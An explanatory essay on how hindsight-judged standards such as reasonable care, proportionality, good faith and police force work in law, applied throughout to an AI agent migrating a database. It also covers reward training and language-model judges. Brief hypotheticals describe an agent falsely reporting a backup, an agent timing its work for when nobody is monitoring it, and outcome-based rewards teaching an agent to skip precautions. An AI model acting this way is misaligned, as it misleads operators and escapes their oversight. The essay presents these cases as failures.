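# Acting well under norms that are judged only in hindsight

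## What does it mean for a norm to be judged only in hindsight?

Some norms leave people to work out for themselves what counts as following them. For example, a driver must take reasonable care, a police officer must use only proportionate force, and a company director must act in good faith. Somebody else, such as a court, an employer or an inquiry, later gives a verdict on whether the conduct was good enough. Such norms now also apply to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending messages.

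Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's records from one database system to another. It can make a backup first, which takes 1 hour and cuts the chance of losing the data from 3% to 1%. A loss would mean 100 hours of work for the company. The operator who set the task didn't mention backups and said only to "take reasonable care".

On these numbers the backup looks worth making. Skipping it has an expected loss of 3 hours (3% of 100). Making it takes 1 hour and leaves an expected loss of 1 hour (1% of 100), for a total of 2. Courts sometimes weigh care similarly. But the one-hour advantage is an average, so it can't be seen in any single migration. An agent that skips the backup keeps the data 97 times in 100 and finishes sooner each time, while an agent that makes the backup still loses the data once in 100. It is also unclear from the words "reasonable care" whether the operator wanted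 the agent to make this calculation or would rather it had stopped to ask.

### Rules and standards

If the operator had written "back up every database before you migrate it", the agent would have faced a rule rather than a standard such as "take reasonable care". Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the speed limit as an example of a rule. Whether a driver has broken the law depends only on whether they drove faster than 65 miles per hour.

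Lawyers use the words "rule" and "standard" loosely. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them only by when each gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content ex ante, before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content ex post, after the act. A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997), gives an example. A legislature can list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Alternatively, it can forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide, after a release, which substances those are.

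On this definition, rules and standards differ only in degree. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of the dangers, people can look up the answer before they act, and the standard works almost as a rule. An operator who writes "reasonable care" but has complained about every missing backup for a year has also given the agent something close to a rule. The definition also separates when a norm's content is settled from how detailed that content is. Standards aren't necessarily subtler than rules, even though a judge may weigh anything, because, as Kaplow points out, judges and parties have limited time and money. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions a stack of expert studies, and tax codes draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a person ought to pay.

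Under either form, someone has to work out what careful conduct is. Kaplow's argument concerns who pays for that work and how many times. With a rule, the lawmaker pays at the start, for the studies and the thresholds, and afterwards actors and adjudicators only consult the list. With a standard the lawmaker saves that expense, but each actor has to study the question and predict the adjudicator, and the adjudicator has to study it again in every case that comes up. In symbols, let F be the extra cost of writing the rule and n the number of occasions on which someone acts. On each occasion let s be what the actor saves by looking the answer up, b the benefit of better conduct, q the chance that someone later judges the act, and a what the adjudicator then saves. The rule is the cheaper form when

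n × (s + b + q × a) > F.

The lawmaker incurs F once, while everything on the left grows with n, so frequency decides whether a rule is worth writing. Suppose a good backup rule takes a team 200 hours to write and saves half an hour per migration. The rule saves as much time as it took to write after 400 migrations, so a firm that moves five databases a year should leave the question to judgment, while a cloud provider that moves thousands should write the rule. Kaplow's example of frequent conduct is the disposal of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, where many small businesses would each have to investigate the same chemicals. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the situation that a rule would cover may never arise. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to n, because many people may comply with a rule without any case reaching court, and a large number of negligence cases may consist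 of accidents that were each unlikely to happen.

The term b concerns people's conduct. When people can easily learn the norm, fewer of them avoid harmless acts out of fear or commit harmful ones in the hope of escaping a penalty. A court may draw fine distinctions when it applies a standard, but these affect conduct only to the extent that people foresaw them.

Rules also have drawbacks. A rule can cover too much or too little. A backup rule would make an agent spend an hour backing up a scratch database that anyone could rebuild in ten minutes, yet an agent that copied the data onto the same failing disk would satisfy it. People can also plan around a precise rule, as tax evaders do. And waiting lets a lawmaker learn more before deciding what the norm requires. Kaplow is sceptical of this last point, because courts often announce a precedent (a decided case that guides or binds later ones,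 and so partly turns a standard into a rule) knowing little more than they knew years before, and a lawmaker can always issue a rule now and revise it later.

For AI agents, there are reasons to use both rules and standards. Copies of one model may carry out the same routine operation a huge number of times, which favours rules. But developers also want agents to handle situations that nobody has listed, and only a standard can cover those. In practice, much of what developers write for their models is standard-like. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that these documents have traditionally been short, with few concrete applications, and that the guidance on a principle such as "uphold fairness" amounts to a handful of brief scenarios. They add that newer documents are longer and more detailed, so the balance may be shifting towards rules.

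### What the agent may not know

An agent facing a standard may not know the facts, how the standard applies to those facts, or who will judge. Each kind of ignorance calls for a different remedy.

The 3% and the 100 hours are estimates. If rebuilding after a loss would actually take 40 hours, the backup saves 0.8 hours on average and takes 1, so a sensible agent skips it. The backup breaks even when a rebuild would take 50 hours. An agent can often reduce this sort of ignorance by checking whether a recent copy already exists, reading the error logs, or asking how long a rebuild would take.

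Even if the agent knew every number exactly, it would not know whether an expected gain of one hour makes the backup obligatory or merely wise, or whether the customers whose records are at stake count for more than the company's working time. It could not learn this by inspecting the database further, but it might by looking at past verdicts or asking the operator.

A judgment made in hindsight also depends on who makes it, because two competent people can read the same file under the same definition and disagree. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) asked trained physicians to review 1,452 closed claims against American doctors and hospitals and say whether medical error had caused the injury. A second physician, unaware of the first review, reviewed about a tenth of the files again. Agreement of this kind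 is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The physicians scored 0.63 on whether there had been an error, with a wide margin of uncertainty. They scored 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnosis. These reviewers had a manual, a day's training and a common definition, and an agent can't count on its eventual judge having any of these.

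The same problem arises when the judge is a machine. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on how models read written rules, reports that different language models, given no guidance on interpretation, interpret the same text differently and sometimes inconsistently. A developer who swaps one model for another may therefore get a system that behaves differently under identical rules.

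### After the act, and with knowledge gained after it

Judging in "hindsight" can mean judging after the act or judging with knowledge gained after the act. A reviewer may assess the migration a year later using only the decision record, which contains everything the agent knew or could readily have found out when it acted and nothing learned later. That verdict is made ex post using ex ante information. Conversely, the rule "Whoever loses the data pays for restoring it" is fixed in advance, but nobody can apply it until the outcome is known.

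Of the two forms, standards are more exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. A judge applying a standard still has to decide what care required, and may already know the outcome by then.

Later knowledge can justify holding someone liable for past harm. Kaplow considers a product that the government bans after discovering that it is dangerous. The product was presumably dangerous all along, and manufacturers who expect to be liable for past harm have a reason to think about safety before the government does. He contrasts this with a pollutant that the government regulates because it damages a newly introduced crop. Earlier emissions did no such damage, so penalising them would serve no purpose. This argument concerns who should bear a cost, however, and one can accept that the manufacturer should pay while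 denying that it was careless given what it could have known at the time.

### Training by reward, and language models as judges

Developers first train a language model to imitate a vast body of mostly human writing by predicting the next piece of text. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem. Each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise its expected reward. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, traces how the source of the reward has changed. Around 2022 it came from a second model trained on human preferences between answers. Later, for mathematics and code, it came from an automatic check of the final answer. Since about 2024 developers have extended the method to agents, which may take from ten to more than a hundred turns before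 receiving a single reward. *ProCredit* (2026) describes a common recipe in which the model attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives one reward at the end, and training favours the attempts that did better than the others.

Where no program can check the answer, developers often use a language-model judge, which reads a task and another model's answer or conduct, usually with written criteria, and returns a score or a preference. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turned the criteria into a checklist and used the judge's score as the training reward, which gave better results than training on a judge's overall rating. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On comparisons scored against human experts' preferences, the best judge reached a kappa of 0.51, while the best judge on a set of questions with objectively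 correct answers reached 0.88. One model came fifth on the first test and twentieth on the second. Two models gave nearly the same verdicts every time they saw the same material but markedly favoured answers in a particular position on the page, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased. Verdicts on reasonable care are surely closer to the expert preferences than to the questions with correct answers.

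Both techniques work best when a check is available. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei proposes that a task is easy to train on when everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. This is a generalisation from experience with benchmarks, not a measured law. A human verdict on whether someone took care meets almost none of these conditions well, and medical malpractice gives some idea of how far it falls short.

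Such verdicts are late and rare. In the claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed, an average of five years passed between the injury and the closing of the file. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched hospital records from New York State with malpractice claims and found that only eight of 280 patients injured by negligent treatment had filed a claim, about 1.5% once the sample is weighted to represent the state. Even a claim seldom leads to a formal judgment, and only 15% of those in Studdert and colleagues' sample ended in a trial verdict. The results are also noisy, with payment matching the reviewers' view of the merits in 73% of claims. In 16% there had been an error and the patient got nothing, and in 10% there had been an injury without error and the patient got money. Some of this mismatch may come from the reviewers' criteria rather than the system, because they were applying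 a definition of medical error, not the legal test of negligence.

The cases that reach a judge are also a skewed sample, since nearly all the claims involved an injury. Suppose 100 agents make a backup before a migration and 100 don't, and on average one agent in the first group and three in the second lose data. If only losses prompt a review, 97 of the agents that skipped the backup will escape review, and one that made a backup will have to explain its loss.

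A developer who cannot wait for verdicts may reward the outcome instead, because it arrives quickly. Suppose the developer trains the migrating agent in groups of eight attempts, four with a backup and four without, and scores each by the hours it takes, including those lost when data is lost. In 85% of the groups nobody loses any data (0.97⁴ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.85), and the attempts without a backup take an hour less. Over a very large number of groups, the occasional loss of 100 hours would correct this if it counted at its full weight. But GRPO, a widely used version of the method, divides each score by the spread of scores within its group. A lost database then counts less than three times as much as an hour saved in a group with no data loss, and the agent learns to skip the backup.

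Even if a verdict did arrive, the agent would learn little from it about what to change. Zhang notes that when one reward covers a whole attempt, a wrong action at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. If the verdict on sixty turns of work is "You did not take reasonable care", the agent can't tell whether the fault was the missing backup, a log it failed to read, or going ahead without asking.

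A language-model judge can grade thousands of attempts and takes seconds on each, so its verdicts are neither delayed nor scarce. But a developer can check whether they match the verdicts people would eventually reach only by comparing them with human verdicts, which still arrive slowly and only for some attempts.

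## How do courts judge reasonable care, proportionality and good faith?

An operator who asks for "reasonable care" is using a phrase that English and American courts have applied for about two centuries. Courts also have long experience with proportionality and good faith, but they handle these standards differently. Depending on the standard, a court may consider a decision from the point of view of the person who made it or ask what a hypothetical careful person would have done. It may consider only the decision record or everything known by the day of the hearing. Under some standards a court can substitute its own answer, while under others it must accept any answer within a range.

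### Reasonable care

In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), Menlove had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that the stack might catch fire, and he answered that he would chance it. The hay and the cottages burned. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment and shouldn't be liable for lacking the highest order of intelligence. The court rejected the argument because care would then mean something different for every defendant. It asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

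Courts now call this imaginary figure the reasonable person. The comparison is objective, so an honest best effort is no defence. Courts still take account of circumstances by imagining the reasonable person in the defendant's position, knowing what the defendant knew and whatever a careful person there would have found out. They compare a child with a careful child of the same age, and a surgeon with a competent surgeon. They make no similar allowance for adult beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one.

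The best-known answer to how much care is enough comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her mooring lines badly. The barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee, whose job was to look after her, had left 21 hours earlier. Her owner claimed for the whole loss, and the court had to decide whether the bargee's absence was itself a lack of care.

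Hand went through the earlier cases and found no general rule. His own court had blamed the owner of one vessel whose bargee had gone ashore for breakfast, and had refused to blame another whose bargee was away from nine in the morning until half past one. Hand thought that no general rule was possible, because the duty depends on the probability P that the vessel breaks away, the size L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

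B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The probability of an accident (P) was high because, in the short days of a wartime January, tugs were constantly moving barges in and out in a hurry. The burden of precautions (B) was modest, though Hand allowed that a barge must not be "the bargee's prison". He concluded only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the man had some excuse for being away. The bargee had invented a story to explain his absence, and the court treated this as evidence that he had no excuse. Hand left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. The owner recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two-thirds of those for the sinking.

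For the database backup, B is 1 hour and the expected harm averted is 0.02 × 100 = 2 hours. Because B is smaller, reasonable care required the backup, and an agent that skipped it was negligent whether or not the data survived.

This calculation departs slightly from Hand's wording. He multiplied L by the whole probability of the accident, but few precautions remove a risk entirely, and a precaution's value depends on how much of the risk it removes. The difference can change the verdict. If a rebuild would take only 40 hours, the backup isn't worth making, but Hand's wording would still require it because the whole expected loss is 1.2 hours. The same reasoning sets an upper limit on care. Suppose, after the first backup, a second copy on another disk would take another hour and cut the chance of a 100-hour loss from 1% to 0.5%. The agent may leave it out because it would reduce the expected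 loss by only half an hour.

Hand doubted that anyone could do these sums in practice. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that statistics on the probability are never available, that the likely injuries can't be estimated even roughly, and that attempts to quantify the test are illusory except to show which factor matters most in a given case. American judges mostly instruct juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without using the formula. The formula owes much of its fame to law schools, and Kelley (2001) remarks in *The Carroll Towing Company Case and the Teaching of Tort Law* that most judges probably accept without question the principles they learned there. The sums may be easier for an agent than Hand supposed, since a provider that has logged thousands of migrations can estimate P quite well. But its logs don't measure how many hours of company time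 a customer's lost medical record is worth.

A common defence is that everyone else does the same. Hand dealt with it fifteen years before the barge case, in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage at the mouth of the Delaware around midnight, in fair weather with no ominous signs. A gale rose the next morning, and two barges sank. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard a weather warning in time to shelter, but the owner had supplied none, and the crews' private sets were out of order.

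Hand held the tugs liable even though only one line of coastal tugs supplied radios to its crews. In a passage reproduced in an Occidental College economics course, he noted that an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have continued to quote his conclusion that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later cases citing the opinion, includes a 2000 New York decision about a trucker and temperature instructions missing from the shipping document.

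The tugs' masters made no obvious mistake that night, given what they could see. The fault was that the tugs lacked an inexpensive way to find out more. A decision record therefore has to include what the agent could easily have found out. An agent that overwrites a table without reading the error log can't defend itself by saying it didn't know the disk was failing.

Courts give much more weight to common practice when the defendant is a doctor. Under the English case *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent, and *Bolitho* (1997) added only that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. But in the American case *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40 and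 only about one in 25,000 of them has the disease. Under Hand's formula, the test was required only if saving one patient's sight was worth more than the cost of some 25,000 tests and of following up the false alarms. The court, which had one blind patient before it, called the test simple and harmless but didn't calculate the total cost.

### Proportionality in war

Hand's formula puts cost and harm on one scale, but the proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common scale. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids any attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol doesn't specify how much advantage justifies a given loss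 of life, and "excessive" is a looser standard than "greater than" would be.

"Expected" and "anticipated" refer to predictions made at the time of the decision. Suppose a commander has watched an ammunition depot for days, sees that the houses beside it are empty, and attacks at night. A family that moved in that evening dies. Their deaths alone don't make the attack unlawful. But a commander who expects to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. The outcome matters for punishment, since only attacks that cause death or serious injury can fall into the Protocol's gravest category of breach.

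A commander could exploit a rule about expectations by deliberately staying ignorant. Article 57 addresses this by regulating what comes before the decision. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack, even after ordering it, if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In *Galić* (2003), a case about the siege of Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia based its test on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances who makes reasonable use of the available information, a standard close to the reasonable person in negligence law.

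The classic case on judging commanders by what they knew predates the Protocol. In autumn 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic withdrew his army from Finland through Finnmark, the northernmost part of Norway. He had the population evacuated and the towns burned so that a pursuing Soviet army would find no shelter, but the Soviet forces didn't pursue him in strength. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him for wanton destruction. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), he pleaded that military necessity required the destruction, given the situation "as it then appeared to him".

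The case against Rendulic was strong. The trial transcript held at Harvard Law School contains the argument that he had many ways to learn where the Soviet troops were, including agents left behind, intercepted radio messages and prisoners. Ferdinand Jodl, one of his corps commanders, testified that the destruction was so plainly unnecessary that he would resign rather than carry out the order again. The tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show there had been no necessity, but it acquitted Rendulic on this charge. In the part of the judgment reproduced in Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*, the judges found that conditions as they appeared to him were enough for him to "honestly conclude" that urgent necessity warranted the decision. They said he might have erred in his judgment but had committed no crime. The tribunal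 convicted him on other charges, for which the Jewish Virtual Library gives a sentence of 20 years.

Lawyers cite the Rendulic case because the tribunal judged a commander on the facts as they appeared to him, but the case concerned the destruction of property under the older law of military necessity and did not involve weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. The tribunal was also lenient. It asked what Rendulic could honestly conclude from those facts and paid little attention to whether he should have investigated further. Under *Galić*, a commander must make reasonable use of the available information, and under Article 57 he has a duty to verify. Given the testimony about agents and intercepts, Rendulic would have had more difficulty defending himself under those standards.

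### Proportionality as a limit on governments

Constitutional and human rights courts use proportionality as a test with several steps. When a government restricts a right, the Supreme Court of Canada follows *R v Oakes* (1986) and asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether it impairs the right as little as possible, and whether its benefits outweigh its harm to the right. The UK Supreme Court set out nearly the same four questions in *Bank Mellat* (2013).

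The order of the steps matters because a measure can fail before the court weighs its benefits against its harms. Police caught David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and Canadian law presumed that anyone who possessed a drug intended to sell it unless they proved otherwise. The court agreed that fighting the drug trade was an important aim. But possessing a small amount doesn't make it likely that a person is a dealer, so the presumption failed the rational connection test and the judges never reached the final balancing step.

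Suppose the migrating agent wants to lock every employee out of the database for a day. Protecting the data from conflicting changes is a good aim, and a lockout would serve it. Letting people read the records without changing them would serve it equally well, so the lockout fails on the third question. An agent that compared only the lockout's total benefit with its total harm might find the benefit greater and never notice the better option. The law of war has a similar requirement in Article 57, but treats it as a separate duty from comparing benefit with harm.

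In these cases courts often pay little attention to how the decision was made. In *Begum v Denbigh High School* (2006), an English school had refused to let a Muslim pupil wear a jilbab, a long garment. The Court of Appeal ruled against the school because it hadn't worked through the right questions in the right order. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling. It held that the court had to decide whether the school had in fact violated the pupil's rights, and that a justified decision didn't violate them even if the head teacher's reasoning was disorderly.

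Judges may also consider facts the decision-maker did not know. In *Wilson v First County Trust* (2003), the House of Lords held that a court should assess a law's compatibility with human rights as of the time the question comes before it, which may be decades after Parliament passed the law. This is a legitimate use of hindsight because the court is deciding whether a restriction may stand, which it can do without finding that any legislator was careless. If the same facts arose in a negligence claim against an official, the court would have to disregard later knowledge.

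### Good faith

"Good faith" covers two requirements, and a person can meet one without meeting the other. In American commercial law, the Uniform Commercial Code includes both, defining good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Honesty depends on the person's actual state of mind, so a trader who sincerely believes something foolish is still honest. Lawyers have called the honesty test on its own the rule of the pure heart and the empty head. Fair dealing concerns conduct, which a court judges by an objective standard.

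In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), a company that sold education savings plans had a contract with a dealer that renewed automatically unless one side gave notice. The company was planning a reorganisation that would have put the dealer under a rival. It misled him about its plans when he asked, then declined to renew the contract. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the company had been free to end the contract and had no general duty to volunteer its plans, but was liable because it had lied about them.

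In *Wastech* (2021), a public authority that could decide where to send Vancouver's waste sent less of it to a distant landfill, and the haulage contractor missed its target profit. Nobody had lied, and the court asked whether the authority had used its discretion in a way unconnected with the purposes for which the contract gave it. The authority had been trying to run the system efficiently and save landfill space, which was what the discretion was for, so the contractor lost. The court didn't ask whether it would have allocated the waste the same way itself.

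An agent can fail either test while passing the other. If it skips the backup and reports that it made one, it is dishonest, even if the data arrives intact. Suppose instead that the operator lets it choose when to run the migration so that it can avoid busy hours. It picks the hour when nobody is monitoring it, and says so. It has been honest, but it has used its discretion for a purpose other than the one it was given for.

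Courts treat company directors most generously. Under the business judgment rule, as Delaware courts apply it, a judge presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. A shareholder who challenges the decision must first overcome that presumption. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware judge William Allen wrote that directors aren't liable even for a decision that a court later considers stupid or egregious, so long as the process behind it was rational or a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests.

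The usual argument for this leniency is that it lets directors take worthwhile risks. A project with a 60% chance of earning $10 million and a 40% chance of losing $5 million is worth $4 million on average, and a shareholder who owns shares in many companies wants the directors of each to accept projects like it. Directors who expected courts to treat the losses as carelessness would turn such projects down, leaving shareholders poorer. In *Joy v. North* (1982), an American appeals court added that litigation is a poor way to reconstruct a business decision, because a choice that was reasonable at the time can look like a wild hunch years later. The argument is weaker where people can't spread their risk. A customer whose only copy of a file is in the migrating database gains nothing from risks the agent takes with other people's files.

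Review of the process can still be severe, as *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) showed. Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale at $55 a share, nearly half above the market price. They did so at a two-hour meeting called at short notice, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive, without having read the sale agreement or seen a valuation. The Supreme Court of Delaware found them grossly negligent for failing to inform themselves, despite the large premium shareholders had received. Many lawyers thought the decision too harsh, and Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness.

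The presumption doesn't protect directors who have a personal stake in the deal either, and a board that never considered a problem can't claim to have exercised judgment about it. Critics of *Van Gorkom* also complained that its main effect was to make boards buy expert opinions and keep longer minutes. An agent could similarly write two pages of deliberation and then do what it was going to do anyway. A reviewer would learn more from whether the agent had checked anything that could have changed its mind.

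### Police force

American law on police force combines an objective test with a warning against hindsight. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. Officer Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was riding in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and ignored his pleas to check his wallet for a diabetic card. Graham was left with a broken foot and other injuries. Connor then learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

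The lower courts had asked, among other things, whether the officers acted maliciously. The Supreme Court held that courts should instead ask whether the officers' conduct was objectively reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. A court must consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. It must judge these from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Whether judges and juries can do this is a separate empirical question.

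Neither malice nor good intentions change whether an officer's use of force is lawful, which depends on whether it was reasonable. Training material from FLETC, the centres that train American federal officers, uses Connor as the example. He may honestly have believed that Graham was a shoplifter, but the test is whether a reasonable officer could have believed it. This test is stricter than the one applied to Rendulic. The law is more forgiving about the officer's choice of action. FLETC's *The “No 20/20 Hindsight” Rule* explains that hindsight may show one option to have been better than another, but the officer need only have chosen one "within the range of reasonableness".

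*Graham* didn't settle how far back a court should look. Several appeals courts examined only the moment when the officer faced a threat. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In 2016 a Texas officer, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes said he had no licence with him and, when Felix ordered him out, restarted the engine. Felix jumped onto the doorsill as the car moved off and fired two shots into it without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, during which an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

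All nine justices rejected this approach. A court must consider the totality of the circumstances, with no time limit. This can help either side, because earlier events may make ambiguous conduct look threatening or innocent. The justices cited a case in which officers shot a driver who had almost come to a standstill, and the shooting was justified because he had just fled for five minutes at speeds that sometimes exceeded 100 miles per hour. *Barnes* therefore extends the decision record further into the past, but the record still includes only facts the officer knew at the time.

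The Court left open whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, for example by stepping onto the sill. Suppose a disk begins to fail halfway through a migration. The agent can either skip its usual checks and immediately copy whatever it can reach, or lose everything. Copying at once is plainly right if judged on those few seconds alone. But the emergency is dangerous only because the agent made no backup an hour earlier. After *Barnes*, a court would look at that hour to understand the emergency, but it is not yet settled in American constitutional law whether the earlier omission makes the later act unreasonable. The difficulty hardly arises in negligence law, because omitting the backup can itself be the careless act.

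Looking further back didn't change the result for the Barnes family. The case returned to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, where Judge Higginbotham had earlier written that he would find the shooting unreasonable on a full view of the facts. In *Barnes v. Felix*, Higginbotham (2025) took that full view and found the shooting reasonable. He relied on the rummaging, the smell of marijuana that Felix reported, the attempt to flee and the danger of a car pulling into the fast lane of a busy toll road. He also relied on a separate opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, on how few safe options an officer has when a driver takes off. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), had called that opinion the best guide to future cases.

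Higginbotham's opinion also notes that investigators later found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. Felix testified that he knew nothing about Barnes, not even his name, so under *Graham* the gun can't help justify the shots. Anyone who reads the opinion will still learn about the gun.

The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, criticised the judge for reaching opposite conclusions on the same facts. The family asked the Supreme Court to take the case again, and their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the common law does not support deadly force against people who might merely escape. Whoever is right, an experienced judge's change of mind shows the risk of open-ended standards. The Supreme Court told judges which facts to consider but left them to decide how much weight to give each.

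Some judges worry that unclear rules lead to over-compliance, in which officers take more care than is best for everyone affected. In a Fifth Circuit (2026) case about a man who got out of a car holding a gun after a chase and a drive-by shooting, one dissenting judge repeated an earlier warning that officers will "stand by and watch" if the rules are "unclear and unknowable". American law reduces this risk by also giving officers qualified immunity. Even an officer who used unreasonable force doesn't have to pay damages unless earlier law had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful.

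In all these fields, a person under review is better off with a record of what they knew and did, even where the other side formally has to prove its case. The standard determines what the record must contain.

| Standard | Whose viewpoint counts | Which information counts | How much deference | What the agent must be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A reasonable person in the agent's position | What the agent knew or should have found out | Little, except where courts defer to professional practice | That it took every precaution costing less than the harm it would avert, whatever others usually do |
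| Proportionality in war | A reasonably well-informed commander | What was reasonably available at the time, updated until the attack is over | Considerable, because "excessive" has no exact measure | What it verified, what harm and advantage it expected, and why it didn't stop |
| Proportionality of limits on rights | The court's own | Often everything known by the hearing | Varies with the subject | An important aim, a measure that serves it, no milder measure that would do as well, and a fair balance |
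| Good faith in contracts | The agent's own for honesty, an outside observer's for fair dealing | What the agent believed, and what its discretion was for | None for lies, a good deal for choices that fit the purpose | That its statements were true to its beliefs and that it used its discretion for the intended purpose |
| Business judgment rule | The directors', if they were honest and had no personal stake | What they had before them, and whether they informed themselves | Very high on substance, less on process | That it gathered the material facts and considered them before deciding |
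| Police force | A reasonable officer on the scene | Facts known to the officer, including earlier events | High, since any choice within a reasonable range will do | The facts it knew, in order, and why they made the force reasonable |

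## Does knowing the outcome distort the judgment?

American judges must not use hindsight when they assess an officer's use of force, and negligence law and the law of war have similar rules. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people who know how a decision turned out usually can't ignore the outcome when they judge it, even when they agree they should. The evidence on language models is less consistent. For both people and models, withholding the outcome is a better safeguard than telling them to ignore it.

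### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

A reviewer who learns that a migration destroyed the data may decide that the loss had been likely all along, which is hindsight bias. Or the reviewer may accept that the chance of a loss was 3% and still think worse of the agent's choice than if the data had survived. This is outcome bias, which means rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out, although the outcome adds nothing relevant.

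The outcome gap measures how much verdicts depend on the outcome that judges learn about. It is the share of judges who condemn a decision after a bad outcome minus the share who condemn the same decision after a good one. Suppose 200 reviewers read the decision record of an agent that skipped a backup. Of the 100 who learn that the data survived, 20 condemn the decision, compared with 55 of the 100 who learn that the data was lost. The outcome gap is 35 percentage points.

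Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper. His participants read accounts of events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each possible ending. Some of them were first told which ending had supposedly occurred, and had to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people would. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports that these participants gave the known ending a higher probability than uninformed participants did. Knowing the ending also changed which facts they considered relevant. Similarly, someone who reads an agent's logs after a disk has failed could easily see one ambiguous disk warning among thousands of lines as important because they know about the failure.

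Baron and Hershey tested whether outcomes affect how people judge a decision even when everyone knows the probabilities. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain had a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On average, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, across all such pairs, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and lower only 9% of the time.

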